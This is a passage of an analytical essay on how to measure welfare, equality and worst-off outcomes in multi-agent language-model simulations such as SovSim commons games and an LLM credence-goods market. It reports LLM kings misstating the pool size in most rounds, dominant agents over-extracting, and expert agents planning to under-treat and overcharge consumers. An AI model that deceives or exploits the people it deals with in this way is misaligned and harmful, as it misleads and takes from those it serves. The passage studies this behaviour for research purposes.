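The design comes from an experiment with human participants. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) studied how a powerful last mover affects efficiency and equity, which they treated as separate outcomes. In their common-pool games, four people start with a shared pool of $120. A participant who extracts $3 receives $1, and all four divide what remains equally. Each $3 extraction therefore reduces the group's total earnings by $2.

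The human participants played once, but SovSim's agents play for up to 12 rounds. After each round the remaining money doubles, up to the cap of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. When the pool holds *P* dollars, agent *i* extracts *z*ᵢ and the four agents together extract *Z*, agent *i* receives

*π*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ/3 + (*P* − *Z*)/4

An agent that takes $3 more gains $1 directly and loses $0.75 from its share of the remainder, so it comes out 25 cents ahead. Each of the other three loses 75 cents. Adding up the four payoffs gives the group's total for the round:

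*Z*/3 + (*P* − *Z*) = *P* − (2/3)*Z*

This total depends on how much the group extracts, but not on who extracts it.

In the symmetric game, the four agents choose at the same time, and each can take at most $30. In the boss game, three workers choose first. The boss then sees what they took and chooses, with the same $30 limit. In the king game, three peasants choose first, and the king can take everything they leave. A fourth game also lets the king announce a false pool size before the peasants choose. All four agents run on the same language model and cannot talk to each other. Borah tested eleven models and ran each game five times per model.

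The best-known sustainable pattern is for each agent to take $15. This leaves $60, which doubles back to $120, and each agent earns 5 + 15 = 20. The last round has no future harvest to protect, so a self-interested agent takes $30. If everyone does so, each earns 10. The total over 12 rounds is then 11 × 80 + 40 = 920, exactly what the groups of three models earned in every symmetric run.

### Most groups lose money overall

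Across the six models in the main results, the total payoff was on average 32% lower with a boss than in the symmetric game, 68% lower with a king and 73% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-4o-mini groups averaged 1,032 in the symmetric game, 195 with a boss and 42 with a king. A researcher who looked only at the total would notice these failures.

In the boss game, however, the total fell by between 24% and 81% for five of the eleven models, mostly because the pool collapsed early. It fell by about 1% for one model and rose for the other five.

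### A higher total and poorer workers

GPT-5 groups, one of the five, averaged 925 in the symmetric game and 942 with a boss. The pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run of both games, and efficiency was 1.000 in both. But with the boss, the equality score fell from 1.000 to 0.938, and the boss took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in every round.

These averages are enough to estimate what each agent earned. Suppose that the three workers earned the same amount, *w*, and that the boss earned *w* + *d*. Only the three pairs that include the boss then have a gap, and the Gini formula counts each gap twice:

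*G* = 6*d* / (2 × 4 × 942) = 0.062, so *d* ≈ 78

Since the four payoffs add up to 942, each worker earned about 216 and the boss about 294. Compared with the symmetric game, where each agent earned about 231, each worker lost about 15, or nearly 7%, and the boss gained about 63, or 27%.

This is calculated from published averages, not reported by Borah, and it assumes that the workers did equally well. The plots of extraction support it, showing the GPT-5 boss taking about $30 a round and each worker about $9. If they take those amounts for eleven rounds and everyone takes $30 in the twelfth and last, the workers earn 216.25 each, the boss earns 293.25 and the total is exactly 942.

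The same pattern explains why the total rose. Compared with four agents taking $15 each, the boss took $15 more and the three workers together took $18 less. This left $63 in the pool instead of $60, which added $2 to the group's total each round. The total reflects only the net effect of the boss taking more and the workers taking less.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-Large-3 groups followed nearly the same pattern, but GPT-4o groups did not. The last three columns below use the same arithmetic and the same assumption of equal workers:

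| Model | Total, symmetric | Total, boss | Equality, boss | Rounds in which the boss over-used | Each agent, symmetric | Each worker | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 925 | 942 | 0.938 | 100% | 231 | 216 | 294 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 931 | 938 | 0.937 | 98% | 233 | 215 | 294 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 901 | 904 | 0.936 | 95% | 225 | 207 | 284 |
| GPT-4o | 1,052 | 1,083 | 0.993 | 8% | 263 | 268 | 278 |

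With GPT-4o, the workers gained about 5 each and the boss about 15. From the totals alone, a researcher would conclude that GPT-4o and GPT-5 groups both do slightly better with a boss. But the 95% confidence interval for each GPT-4o total extends more than 40 either way, or about 11 per agent, so the workers' gain is uncertain. The intervals for GPT-5 are only 3 and 5 either way. The fifth model with a higher total, Gemma-3-27B, went from 694 to 988. Its workers also seem to have gained, but its symmetric runs varied too much for a reliable comparison.

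Five runs per game is a small sample, even where the intervals are narrow. Borah set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which makes their answers nearly deterministic, so agreement between GPT-5's runs doesn't show that the pattern would hold under a different prompt or setting. He varied the temperature only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and only in the symmetric and king games. GPT-5 and most of the other models have successors, which may behave differently.

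The efficiency score does not help here because it measures extraction instead of payoff. It divides the group's total extraction by the $720 that the group could take sustainably over 12 rounds, and it cannot exceed 1. But extraction lowers the group's payoff. GPT-4o groups with a boss had an efficiency of 0.743 and earned 141 more than GPT-5 groups with an efficiency of 1.000.

The choice of comparison also matters, because the total looks good only against a symmetric game in which everyone took $15. If the GPT-5 workers and the boss had each taken $9, they would have left $84 and earned $24 each that round. The boss took $30 instead, which raised its own earnings by $1.75 to $25.75 and lowered each worker's by $5.25 to $18.75. Over the whole run, a restrained boss would have brought the total to 1,096 instead of 942, if the workers had behaved the same way. In a first round that Borah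 published for another model, o3, the workers and the boss did take $9 each.

### Why the equality score looks mild

In most rounds, the GPT-5 boss extracted more than three times as much as each worker, yet the equality score was 0.938, which is close to perfect. The score is high because every agent also received $15.75 a round from the money left in the pool. Like a starting endowment, this equal amount raises the total without changing the gaps between agents. For extraction alone, the same pattern gives an equality score of about 0.77.

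In a more extreme case from the king game, GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what the peasants left, and the pool collapsed after a single round. The equality score was still 0.653, which is near the middle of the possible range because four agents cannot score below 0.25. With a total of 42, that score implies about 25 for the king and just under 6 for each peasant.

The equality score didn't fall further because the peasants had taken from the resource before the king moved. The score leaves out their main loss, the eleven rounds that never took place. An agent in GPT-4o-mini's symmetric game earned about 258 over the full run. Because of the king's behaviour, each peasant earned about 98% less than that, and the king earned about 90% less. The equality score compares agents within one run, so it cannot show that all four would have earned far more in the symmetric game.

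Borah reports that human kings in an experiment by Cox and colleagues took much less, $18.16 on average, compared with $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini kings in their first round. The humans took less even though they played only once and had no future harvest to protect, while the GPT-4o-mini kings risked losing the harvests of eleven more rounds.

Letting the king lie had a clearer effect on equality than on the total. In the game with false announcements, kings from six models misstated the pool size in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by making it sound smaller. Compared with the ordinary king game, the average total fell from 308 to 260, which was not statistically significant. The equality score fell by 0.10 from 0.886, and the king's share of what the peasants left rose by 9 percentage points. Both of these changes were significant. Borah concludes that lying redistributes the pool without a detectable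 effect on collapse. The evidence for redistribution is the stronger part of this conclusion, because a 16% fall in the total could be real and still not reach significance with 30 runs per game.

### Over-usage by role

The equality score also doesn't show which agent took more. For this, SovSim reports over-usage separately for the dominant agent and its subordinates. GovSim's formula compares each harvest with the sustainable limit for the whole group. SovSim divides that limit, which is half the pool, by the number of agents, so an equal share for four agents is *P*/8, or $15 from a full pool. An agent over-uses in a round if it takes more than that:

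Over-usage of a role = decisions in that role with *z*ᵢ > *P*/8 ÷ all decisions in that role

In GPT-5's boss game, the boss exceeded its share in every round, while the workers exceeded theirs in 7.8% of rounds. Pooling the four agents would give 31%, the same result as if each agent had exceeded its share in 31% of rounds.

In an earlier GovSim experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish a pattern of harvesting for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. Mean gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8 and the equality score from 94.4 to 71.7 out of 100, while pooled over-usage rose only from 10.8% to 15.7%. The pooled figure does not distinguish excessive harvests by the newcomer from excessive harvests by the original four in response. The equality score is also hard to interpret here, because the newcomer missed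 the first three months of every run and most runs collapsed before month twelve.

Gemini-3.1-Flash is an even clearer example, because the dominant agent did well in one game and badly in another. The two games had similar equality scores (0.952 with a boss and 0.960 with a king) and similar totals (909 and 916). But the boss over-used the resource in 85% of rounds and its workers in 8%, whereas the king over-used it in 8% and its peasants in every round. If the subordinates in each game earned equal amounts, the boss finished about 58 ahead of each worker, and the king about 49 behind each peasant.

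Role-level over-usage measures how often agents take more than their share, but not how much more. In Llama-3.3-70B's king game, the rate is 50% for both the king and the peasants. In a published example, the peasants took $15 each in the first round, exactly their share, and the king took $60. The remaining $15 doubled to $30. In the second round, the peasants took $9 each, more than their new share of $3.75, and the pool collapsed. Each role over-used in one of the two rounds, although the king had caused most of the depletion in the first. These moves give 24.5 to the king and 12.5 to each peasant, which matches the published total of 62 and equality score of 0.855.

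The measure also doesn't show why an agent took too much. The peasants run by o4-mini over-used the resource in every round of the king game. In one published explanation, a peasant argued that without an enforceable agreement everyone would take the maximum each period, so it should do the same. Peasants run by o3 reasoned that the king would probably take anything they left. Their over-use may have been a defence against the king, but the measure counts it the same as greed.

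### One agent instructed to be uncooperative

SovSim's prompts give the agents roles and rules without telling them to be greedy. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) deliberately made one GovSim agent uncooperative to test the effect. They defined six behaviours: greedy exploitation, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing early and panic buying. Before each simulation, a separate language model wrote several month-by-month plans for the chosen behaviour and scored them. The highest-scoring plan became the agent's instructions, and the separate model revised the remaining months after each turn. One greedy plan was to take 25 units a month until almost nothing was left.

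For five of the six models tested, the uncooperative agent reduced mean gain by at least 44%, so a researcher could again detect the problem from the total. The exception was Mistral-7B:

| Mistral-7B groups | Months survived | Mean gain | Gini coefficient | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.05 | 43% |
| One uncooperative agent | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.19 | 80% |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to manage the resource even without an uncooperative agent, which explains why the gain was low. The gain was the same under both conditions because the Mistral-7B agents, like the Llama-3 groups in GovSim's river version, emptied the pool in the first month and so always divided the same 100 units. An uncooperative agent could take units from the others but could not reduce the group's total, because there were no later harvests.

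The paper gives the group size as four, but a gain of 20.0 after an immediate collapse and the reported 120.0 under full cooperation both match five agents. In a group of five, the Gini coefficient would be 0.19 if one agent received 39 units and the other four about 15 each. This split may not have occurred in any single run, because the figures for uncooperative groups are averages over all six behaviours. For example, a punishing agent might cooperate until another agent exceeded a limit, while a greedy agent took the maximum from the start.

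The same thing happens in SovSim when agents empty a full pool in the first round. Together they extract $120, so the total is always $40. In the king games, Borah reports a total of exactly 40 for several models, but their equality scores range from 0.665 down to 0.250. The lowest score came from Grok-4.1 groups with a king who could lie. Since 0.250 is the minimum for four agents, the king must have received all 40.

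Kulshreshtha and colleagues told the agent how to behave, so their results show how much damage an uncooperative agent can do, but not how often a language model would behave that way without such instructions. SovSim is better evidence of how often that would happen, although Borah still chose which agent had the power. He also checked whether the word "king" had encouraged the model to role-play. With neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini still destroyed the pool in all five runs and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. He made this check only for the king game and those two models, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the word "boss" on GPT-5.

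### Inequality and exploitation

An inequality index measures only how payoffs are distributed, and a gap between two payoffs does not establish that one agent exploited the other. Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation*, define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of others. Calling the GPT-5 boss exploitative therefore requires showing that it took advantage of the workers and that doing so was unfair. Wertheimer and Zwolinski ask whether such unfairness lies in how resources are distributed, in a violation of someone's rights, or in the procedure or substance of the dealings, and whether the exploiter's motives matter.

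The rules of the boss game favour the boss less than the name suggests, because the workers had the same $30 limit and could have taken more. But if they had returned to $15 each while the boss kept taking $30, the pool would have shrunk to $90 after one round and $30 after two, and the third round would have emptied it. The workers therefore had to accept a smaller harvest or lose the resource. One o3 worker made this calculation explicitly in its first round, expecting the boss to take $30 and concluding that the workers should limit themselves to about $10 each.

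People with more power can also benefit from others' restraint without showing any themselves. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) describes players who adjusted their own rate of cooperation to force others to cooperate more than they did. GPT-5's averages don't establish this kind of extortion, because the boss took about $30 throughout. A researcher could test for it by changing how much the workers take and seeing whether the boss rewards restraint or punishes a lack of it.

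The boss's motives also make it harder to judge whether it exploited the workers. Two human annotators read ten explanations that GPT-5 gave as boss and classified 80% as prosocial, meaning concerned with joint outcomes or other agents' welfare. Yet the boss over-used in every round. It could present its maximum harvest as sustainable because taking $30 after three workers have taken $9 each leaves enough to refill the pool. If the effect on the workers is enough to establish exploitation, their loss is evidence of it. If a selfish motive is required, the explanations are evidence against it, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

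An agent can also mislead others without leaving much trace in the payoffs. The o3 kings misstated the size of the pool in 91% of rounds, yet their groups had an equality score of 0.953. In one published first round, the king told the peasants that the pool held $80 when it held $120, then took nothing. Someone who objects to deception itself would fault that king even though the peasants earned more than it did.

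## Minimum welfare and the worst-off agent

In SovSim, a boss slightly raised the total of GPT-5 groups but left each worker with less. A researcher can detect this loss from minimum welfare, the payoff of the worst-off agent in a run:

*W*ₘᵢₙ = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

In the ten-agent example, the minimum is 10 in outcome A, 8 in C and 1 in B. It therefore ranks C well above B, although the Gini coefficient rates C as slightly less equal. Unlike the Gini coefficient, the minimum still makes sense when agents lose money, and it does not improve if all the higher payoffs in B are cut to 1.

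Even in a two-player game, the minimum can distinguish outcomes that have the same total. In Chicken, each player either yields or presses on. Suppose both get 3 if both yield, a lone yielder gets 1 while the other player gets 5, and both get nothing if neither yields. The total is 6 whether one player yields or both do, but the minimum is 3 if both yield and 1 if only one does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in such games, notes that these ties are common in its Chicken scenarios. It still reports only the total in its main results, because the two measures mostly agreed across its games. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier study whose performance score was equivalent to a sum, and added the minimum to check whether a deal ignored one agent's interests.

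The maximin rule is to choose the outcome with the highest minimum. Game theorists also use "maximin" for a player's security value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a game in which the two differ. Each of two agents can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, but the outcome with the highest minimum is mutual cooperation, which has a total payoff of 6.

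### Rawls and Harsanyi

Researchers often call the minimum "Rawlsian welfare", after the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. One of his answers was the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

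This principle is narrower than the measure named after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that Rawls's least advantaged are a class, such as unskilled workers, not the single unluckiest person. He compared their shares of income, wealth and positions of responsibility, not their welfare. The principle also applies only within the limits set by equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

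The economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment before Rawls but thought that rational people in it would maximise their expected utility, which for someone with an equal chance of being anyone means maximising average utility. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) first attacks maximin as a rule for making choices. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids taking it, however unlikely a crash is.

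His second objection is moral. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the healthier patient would gain far more. More generally, the principle puts the worst-off person's smallest interest above everyone else's most important interests. In a sandbox with ten agents, ranking outcomes by the minimum payoff places an outcome in which every agent gets 10 above one in which one agent gets 9.9 and the other nine get 1,000 each.

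Rawls (1974) replies in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and he defends the first without using the second. This answers the objection based on the flight to Chicago. He later conceded that the choice rule alone could not justify the difference principle, because people who don't know their position could also accept a society that guarantees everyone a decent minimum and then maximises average utility, since nobody in it would face disaster. By then, his main argument for the difference principle was reciprocity, meaning that the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off.

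Reciprocity does not apply to the example of the two patients, because neither takes anything from the other. Rawls replied to that example by saying that maximin applies to the basic institutions of a society, not to small-scale decisions such as a doctor's. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense", because a health service faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients, and nobody has said how many people must be involved before the moral principles change. Rawls also argued that giving a person's interests less priority because others would benefit more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that denying people a resource they do not own is not using them, and that if it were, refusing one person's urgent need to meet another's trivial one would be worse.

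Harsanyi still considered maximin a useful approximation in some practical work, such as setting income tax, because it requires fewer detailed comparisons of how much different people benefit. A sandbox researcher can also use the minimum as an approximation. Rawls's reply about scale means that his principle does not apply to a game with ten agents, so calling the measure "Rawlsian" lends it little support. Harsanyi's objection applies fully when a researcher maximises only the minimum. It matters much less when the researcher reports the total alongside it, because readers can then see that the outcome with a minimum of 9.9 has a total of about 9,010.

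### Leximin and softer versions

*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but adds that a plain sum is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise. Several of the others favour the worst-off without ignoring everybody else.

Leximin is the rule closest to the minimum. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, defines it by sorting the payoffs in each outcome from lowest to highest. The outcome with the higher lowest payoff is better. If the lowest payoffs are equal, the second-lowest decide, and so on. Leximin therefore ranks outcome B above its levelled-down version, whereas the minimum treats them as equally good. It considers only which payoffs are larger, so it gives the same ranking for dollars as for the logarithm of dollars. However, no formula can turn leximin into a single score, so researchers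 can use it to rank runs but cannot average it or plot it over time. It also keeps the absolute priority for the worst-off that Harsanyi objected to.

A lower-tail mean, such as the average payoff of the poorest tenth, is less extreme than the minimum. In a population of 100 it averages ten payoffs, but in a population of ten it equals the minimum because the poorest tenth is one agent.

Generalised Gini weights cover most of these measures in one formula. If *x*₍₁₎ is the lowest payoff, *x*₍₂₎ the next and so on, the score is

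*W* = *w*₁*x*₍₁₎ + *w*₂*x*₍₂₎ + … + *w*ₙ*x*₍ₙ₎

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires that no weight is negative, that the weights add up to 1, and that no agent has a larger weight than a poorer one. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits the function to the economist John Weymark, who published it in 1981. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest payoff gives the minimum. The ordinary Gini weights give the mean multiplied by the equality score. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that giving every agent above the bottom a tiny weight produces a maximin rule that still counts their gains, and that making each weight vastly larger than the next one approaches leximin.

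These measures can disagree about the same three outcomes. Here there are twenty agents, so the lowest tenth is two agents, and the last column uses the ordinary Gini weights, which run from 0.0975 for the poorest agent to 0.0025 for the richest:

| Outcome | Mean | Minimum | Place under leximin | Mean of lowest tenth | Gini weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: one gets 2, nineteen get 12 | 11.5 | 2 | Third | 7 | 11.0 |
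| E: ten get 3, ten get 27 | 15.0 | 3 | Second | 3 | 9.0 |
| F: one gets 3, nineteen get 9 | 8.7 | 3 | First | 6 | 8.4 |

E has the highest mean, although half its agents are poor. E and F have the same minimum, but leximin ranks F first because its second-poorest agent gets 9, compared with 3 in E. The lowest-tenth mean and the Gini weights both rank D first, although D contains the poorest agent, but they order E and F differently. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results could make any of the three outcomes look best.

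### A group just above the bottom

The minimum depends only on the poorest agent's payoff. If the nine richer agents in outcome B each fall from 11 to 2, the total drops from 100 to 19 but the minimum is still 1. An institution that keeps half its agents just above the lowest payoff can therefore have the same minimum as one that keeps only one agent there.

The minimum also doesn't show which role the poorest agent had. One remedy is to compute the mean payoff for each role and report the lowest, which is closer to Rawls's concern with the worst-off class. But a role's mean can hide a badly off individual. With five buyers and five sellers, the sellers in C average 8, while those in B average 9 if the loser is a seller. The lowest role mean therefore ranks B above C, whereas the minimum ranks C above B. A study of both exploited agents and disadvantaged groups needs both figures.

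### Chance and population size

The minimum also tends to fall as the number of agents grows, because a larger population is more likely to include an agent with very bad luck. If payoffs are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the expected minimum is about 1.0 standard deviations below the mean for four agents, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for 100. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected minimums are roughly 90, 85 and 75. Judged by the minimum, the largest population looks much worse for its worst-off agent, even though every agent has the same prospects in all three populations.

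Researchers should therefore not compare the raw minimum of a four-agent SovSim group with that of a twenty-agent election. One solution is to draw random groups of four from the larger population and compute the minimum of each. Another is to use the lower-tail mean, which changes much less with population size. Under the same assumptions, the mean of the lowest tenth lies about 1.5 standard deviations below the overall mean for ten agents, 1.6 for twenty and 1.7 for 100. Real payoffs in a commons are rarely independent or normal, so a correction based directly on these figures would be unreliable.

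The minimum also varies more from run to run than the mean, because it depends on a single payoff. For ten agents with independent normal payoffs, the standard deviation of the minimum across runs is about 0.59 of an individual agent's, compared with 0.32 for the mean. For 100 agents, the figures are 0.43 and 0.10. A study with five runs per condition might therefore detect a modest change in the mean but miss a change of the same size in the minimum.

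### Bad luck, bad treatment or bad play

A low minimum may also reflect the agent's own choices or abilities. In the elections run by Faulkner and colleagues, the altruistic candidates harvested very little because they were instructed to favour the group. In a population of different language models, the weakest negotiator may have the lowest welfare under almost any rules, so a researcher who tries to raise the minimum could end up redesigning the market around one incompetent agent.

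Moulin describes a similar objection, that judging whole societies by welfare alone ignores people's responsibility for how well they do. Rawls partly avoided the problem by restricting the least advantaged to people who contribute their share of work. Those who could work but refused had to "somehow support themselves", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. A sandbox measure that takes the lowest payoff has no such restriction.

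Researchers can investigate why an agent does badly by swapping agents between roles. The rules or the other agents are the more likely cause if a different model does just as badly in the same role, while the model's own play is more likely to blame if it also does badly in other roles. Researchers can also compare the agent's average payoff with its security value, which is the most it could have guaranteed itself regardless of what the others did. An agent that averages less than this has made a mistake.

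### The cost of a higher minimum

How much raising the minimum reduces the total payoff depends on the game. In an example from Moulin, people share a radio with five stations, and each person likes exactly one. Playing the most popular station all the time maximises total enjoyment, while playing each station a fifth of the time maximises the minimum. If one station has 96 fans and the others have one each, the first policy gives 96 units of enjoyment and the second gives 20. Moulin finds equal time much more attractive if each station carries news from a different listener's home town, because listening then meets a need instead of a taste. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so we can't judge from them alone whether the loss is worthwhile.

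In other games the minimum can rise with almost no loss of total welfare. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) tested this in a ten-agent version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. An agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time it cleans. One language model wrote a Python program that controlled all ten agents and could give them different jobs. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly revised the first one's instructions, feedback and tools, and kept the changes that raised a chosen score. That score was the agents' total reward in half the runs and the lowest reward of any agent in the other half.

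Each figure below averages two runs. Gallego reports total reward per time step, converted here to a mean per agent over the 1,000-step episode:

| Model that wrote the program | Score to be raised | Mean payoff | Lowest payoff | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 320 | −211 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Minimum | 316 | 290 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 312 | −196 | 0.66 |
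| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimum | 257 | 179 | 0.91 |

With Gemini, aiming to raise the minimum lowered total welfare by about 1% and turned the worst-off agent's loss of 211 into a gain of 290. With Sonnet, the total fell by about 18%. That figure is very uncertain, because the means and maxima Gallego reports imply that the two Sonnet runs with this objective averaged about 221 and 293 per agent. The Gemini totals under the two objectives overlap, so the 1% drop could easily be chance, but the rise in the minimum is far too large to be.

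The programs explain why aiming for the minimum could lower total welfare so little. When the goal was the total, the second model wrote programs with fixed roles, in which some agents always cleaned and were worse off for it while the others ate. When the goal was the minimum, the programs in three of the four runs rotated the cleaning. In the fourth, all the agents switched between cleaning and collecting together. Some agents have to clean under either goal, so sharing the work lowers the total only slightly if the program coordinates it well. Gallego attributes the larger loss with Sonnet to that model's difficulty in writing such programs.

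Gallego also ran Gathering, in which four agents collect apples that regrow on a timer and nobody has to clean. Maximising the total already gave the worst-off agent about 580, close to the mean of around 625. He concludes that fairness needs a deliberate mechanism when the burden of cooperation falls on only some agents, but arises without one when all agents face the same situation. Two games are weak evidence for a general rule. A single program also controlled every agent, so the results show that a planner can rotate a burden with little loss, but they don't show whether self-interested agents would agree to it.

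Equality cannot replace minimum welfare as a measure, as one failed run shows. For comparison, Gallego used an automated method that rewrites only the prompt. In one run with Sonnet, where the goal was to maximize the minimum, every agent cleaned and none ever ate. The agents had a perfect equality score of 1.00, but they lost an average of 287 each, and the worst-off lost about 300.

Studies of other learning systems also find that how much helping the worst-off reduces the total depends on the circumstances. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a traffic-light controller to help the direction with the worst traffic. Of the methods compared, it gave the worst-off direction the best result, and the other directions also did far better than under one rival method. *FairDICE* (2025), which learns from recorded data, has a parameter that shifts its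 goal from the total towards the minimum. Total performance stayed strong over a wide range of parameter values, apparently because putting less weight on high returns kept the system closer to the data it had learned from.

A less demanding approach is to guarantee a floor and then maximise the total, which is similar to the alternative that Rawls found hard to refute. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) did this for groups in a small simulated environment where the most rewarding behaviour was to visit one group and stay there. As the required floor rose, the total fell, until every group received the same average. Researchers can use the resulting curve to see how much each increase in the floor reduces the total, which they cannot learn from a single run that maximises the minimum.

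In negotiations, the minimum also shows how unequally the two sides divide what they gain. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language-model buyers and sellers on 160 tasks, with rewards that add up to at most 1:

| Model | Sum of rewards | Lower of the two rewards | Lower reward as share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.54 | 0.148 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 29% |
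| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 29% |

The sum and the minimum rank these models in the same order, but with every model the side that did worse received well under a third of the gains (last column, calculated from the published averages). Failed negotiations count as 0 for both sides, and so do deals that leave one side worse off than no deal, so the minimum in this study cannot show how much a buyer or seller lost by accepting a bad deal.

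## When one side of a market ends up worse off than outside it

An agent's outside option is the payoff it would have received by not taking part. An agent that earns 5 has gained if its outside option was 0 and lost if it was 10, so the lowest payoff in a run is not necessarily a loss. An agent's shortfall is the amount by which its payoff falls below its outside option or another stated baseline. This comparison matters in a market because a trade can increase the two sides' combined payoff and still leave one side worse off than if it had refused.

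### Experts who cheat and consumers who keep buying

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for credence goods. These are services, such as medical or legal advice, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Four experts sell to four consumers, and all eight agents run on GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

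In each round every consumer has a problem, which is big or small with equal probability. Only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who has to pay even if the treatment fails.

At the start of a round, each expert posts one price for each treatment. Each consumer then chooses an expert or stays out and receives 1.6. An expert without customers earns nothing. In the condition that Erlei and Meub call "no institution", no rule restrains the experts, who can cheat in several ways:

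- Under-treatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, which leaves the problem unsolved.
- Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.
- Over-treatment means giving the expensive treatment for a small problem, which wastes 4.

Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each per condition. In half the conditions, consumers could recognise experts they had dealt with before, so experts could build a reputation with individual customers. In the other half, the software shuffled the experts' labels every round. Erlei and Meub also varied the experts' goals, prompting self-interested experts to maximise their own payoff and "efficiency-loving" experts to maximise the combined payoff of themselves and the customer.

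Self-interested experts planned to under-treat nearly every big problem and almost always overcharged. Few consumers bought at the high opening prices, but nearly all bought from about the fourth round, when prices had fallen. Erlei and Meub conclude that consumers looked at how low prices were and ignored the experts' incentive to cheat.

A single trade shows why this raises the total. Suppose an expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges *p*. The treatment works half the time, so the consumer expects 5 − *p*. The expert earns *p* − 2, so together they expect 3. Without the trade they would have had 1.6 between them, so it adds 1.4 to the expected total at any price. But the consumer comes out ahead only if *p* is below 3.4. In the markets with self-interested experts and reputation, consumers paid 4.1 on average. At that price, the consumer expects 0.9 and the expert gets 2.1.

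### All the measures on one dataset

If nobody trades, each of the four consumers collects 1.6 per round, for a combined total of about 102 over 16 rounds, and the experts collect nothing. This outcome was realistic, because consumers in single-round versions of the same market stayed away from every kind of expert except the efficiency-loving ones.

The first two rows below give each group's total over 16 rounds. For the efficiency-loving experts, Erlei and Meub pooled the markets with and without reputation. The other rows use the formulas from earlier sections and divide each group's total equally among its four members, so they don't show differences within the groups.

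| | Nobody trades | Self-interested experts, reputation | Self-interested experts, no reputation | Efficiency-loving experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers' total | 102 | 55 | 160 | 405 |
| Experts' total | 0 | 100 | 84 | −60 |
| Total welfare | 102 | 155 | 244 | 345 |
| Mean payoff | 12.8 | 19.4 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Mean × equality score | 6.4 | 16.6 | 25.8 | 14.1 |
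| Minimum welfare | 0 | 14 | 21 | −15 |
| Consumers' shortfall from outside option | 0 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Experts' shortfall from outside option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In the first two columns, total welfare is about 50% higher with self-interested experts and reputation than with no trade. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.50 to about 0.15, the minimum rises from 0 to about 14, and the mean multiplied by the equality score more than doubles. The market is an improvement by all of these measures, yet consumers lose almost half of what they would have received by staying out.

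Inequality fell because of that loss. Without trade, consumers have about 26 each and experts have nothing, so any moderate transfer from consumers to experts lowers the Gini coefficient, even if the experts obtain it by cheating. The minimum payoff rises from 0 to 14 because the worst-off agents are experts when nobody trades and consumers in the market with reputation. Neither measure compares a consumer's payoff with what the same consumer would have had without trade.

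The efficiency-loving market has the highest total of the four, but its experts lose money. Here the minimum does show the problem, because it is negative. Negative values also make the ordinary Gini coefficient unreliable. The version corrected for losses is 0.50, the same as when nobody trades.

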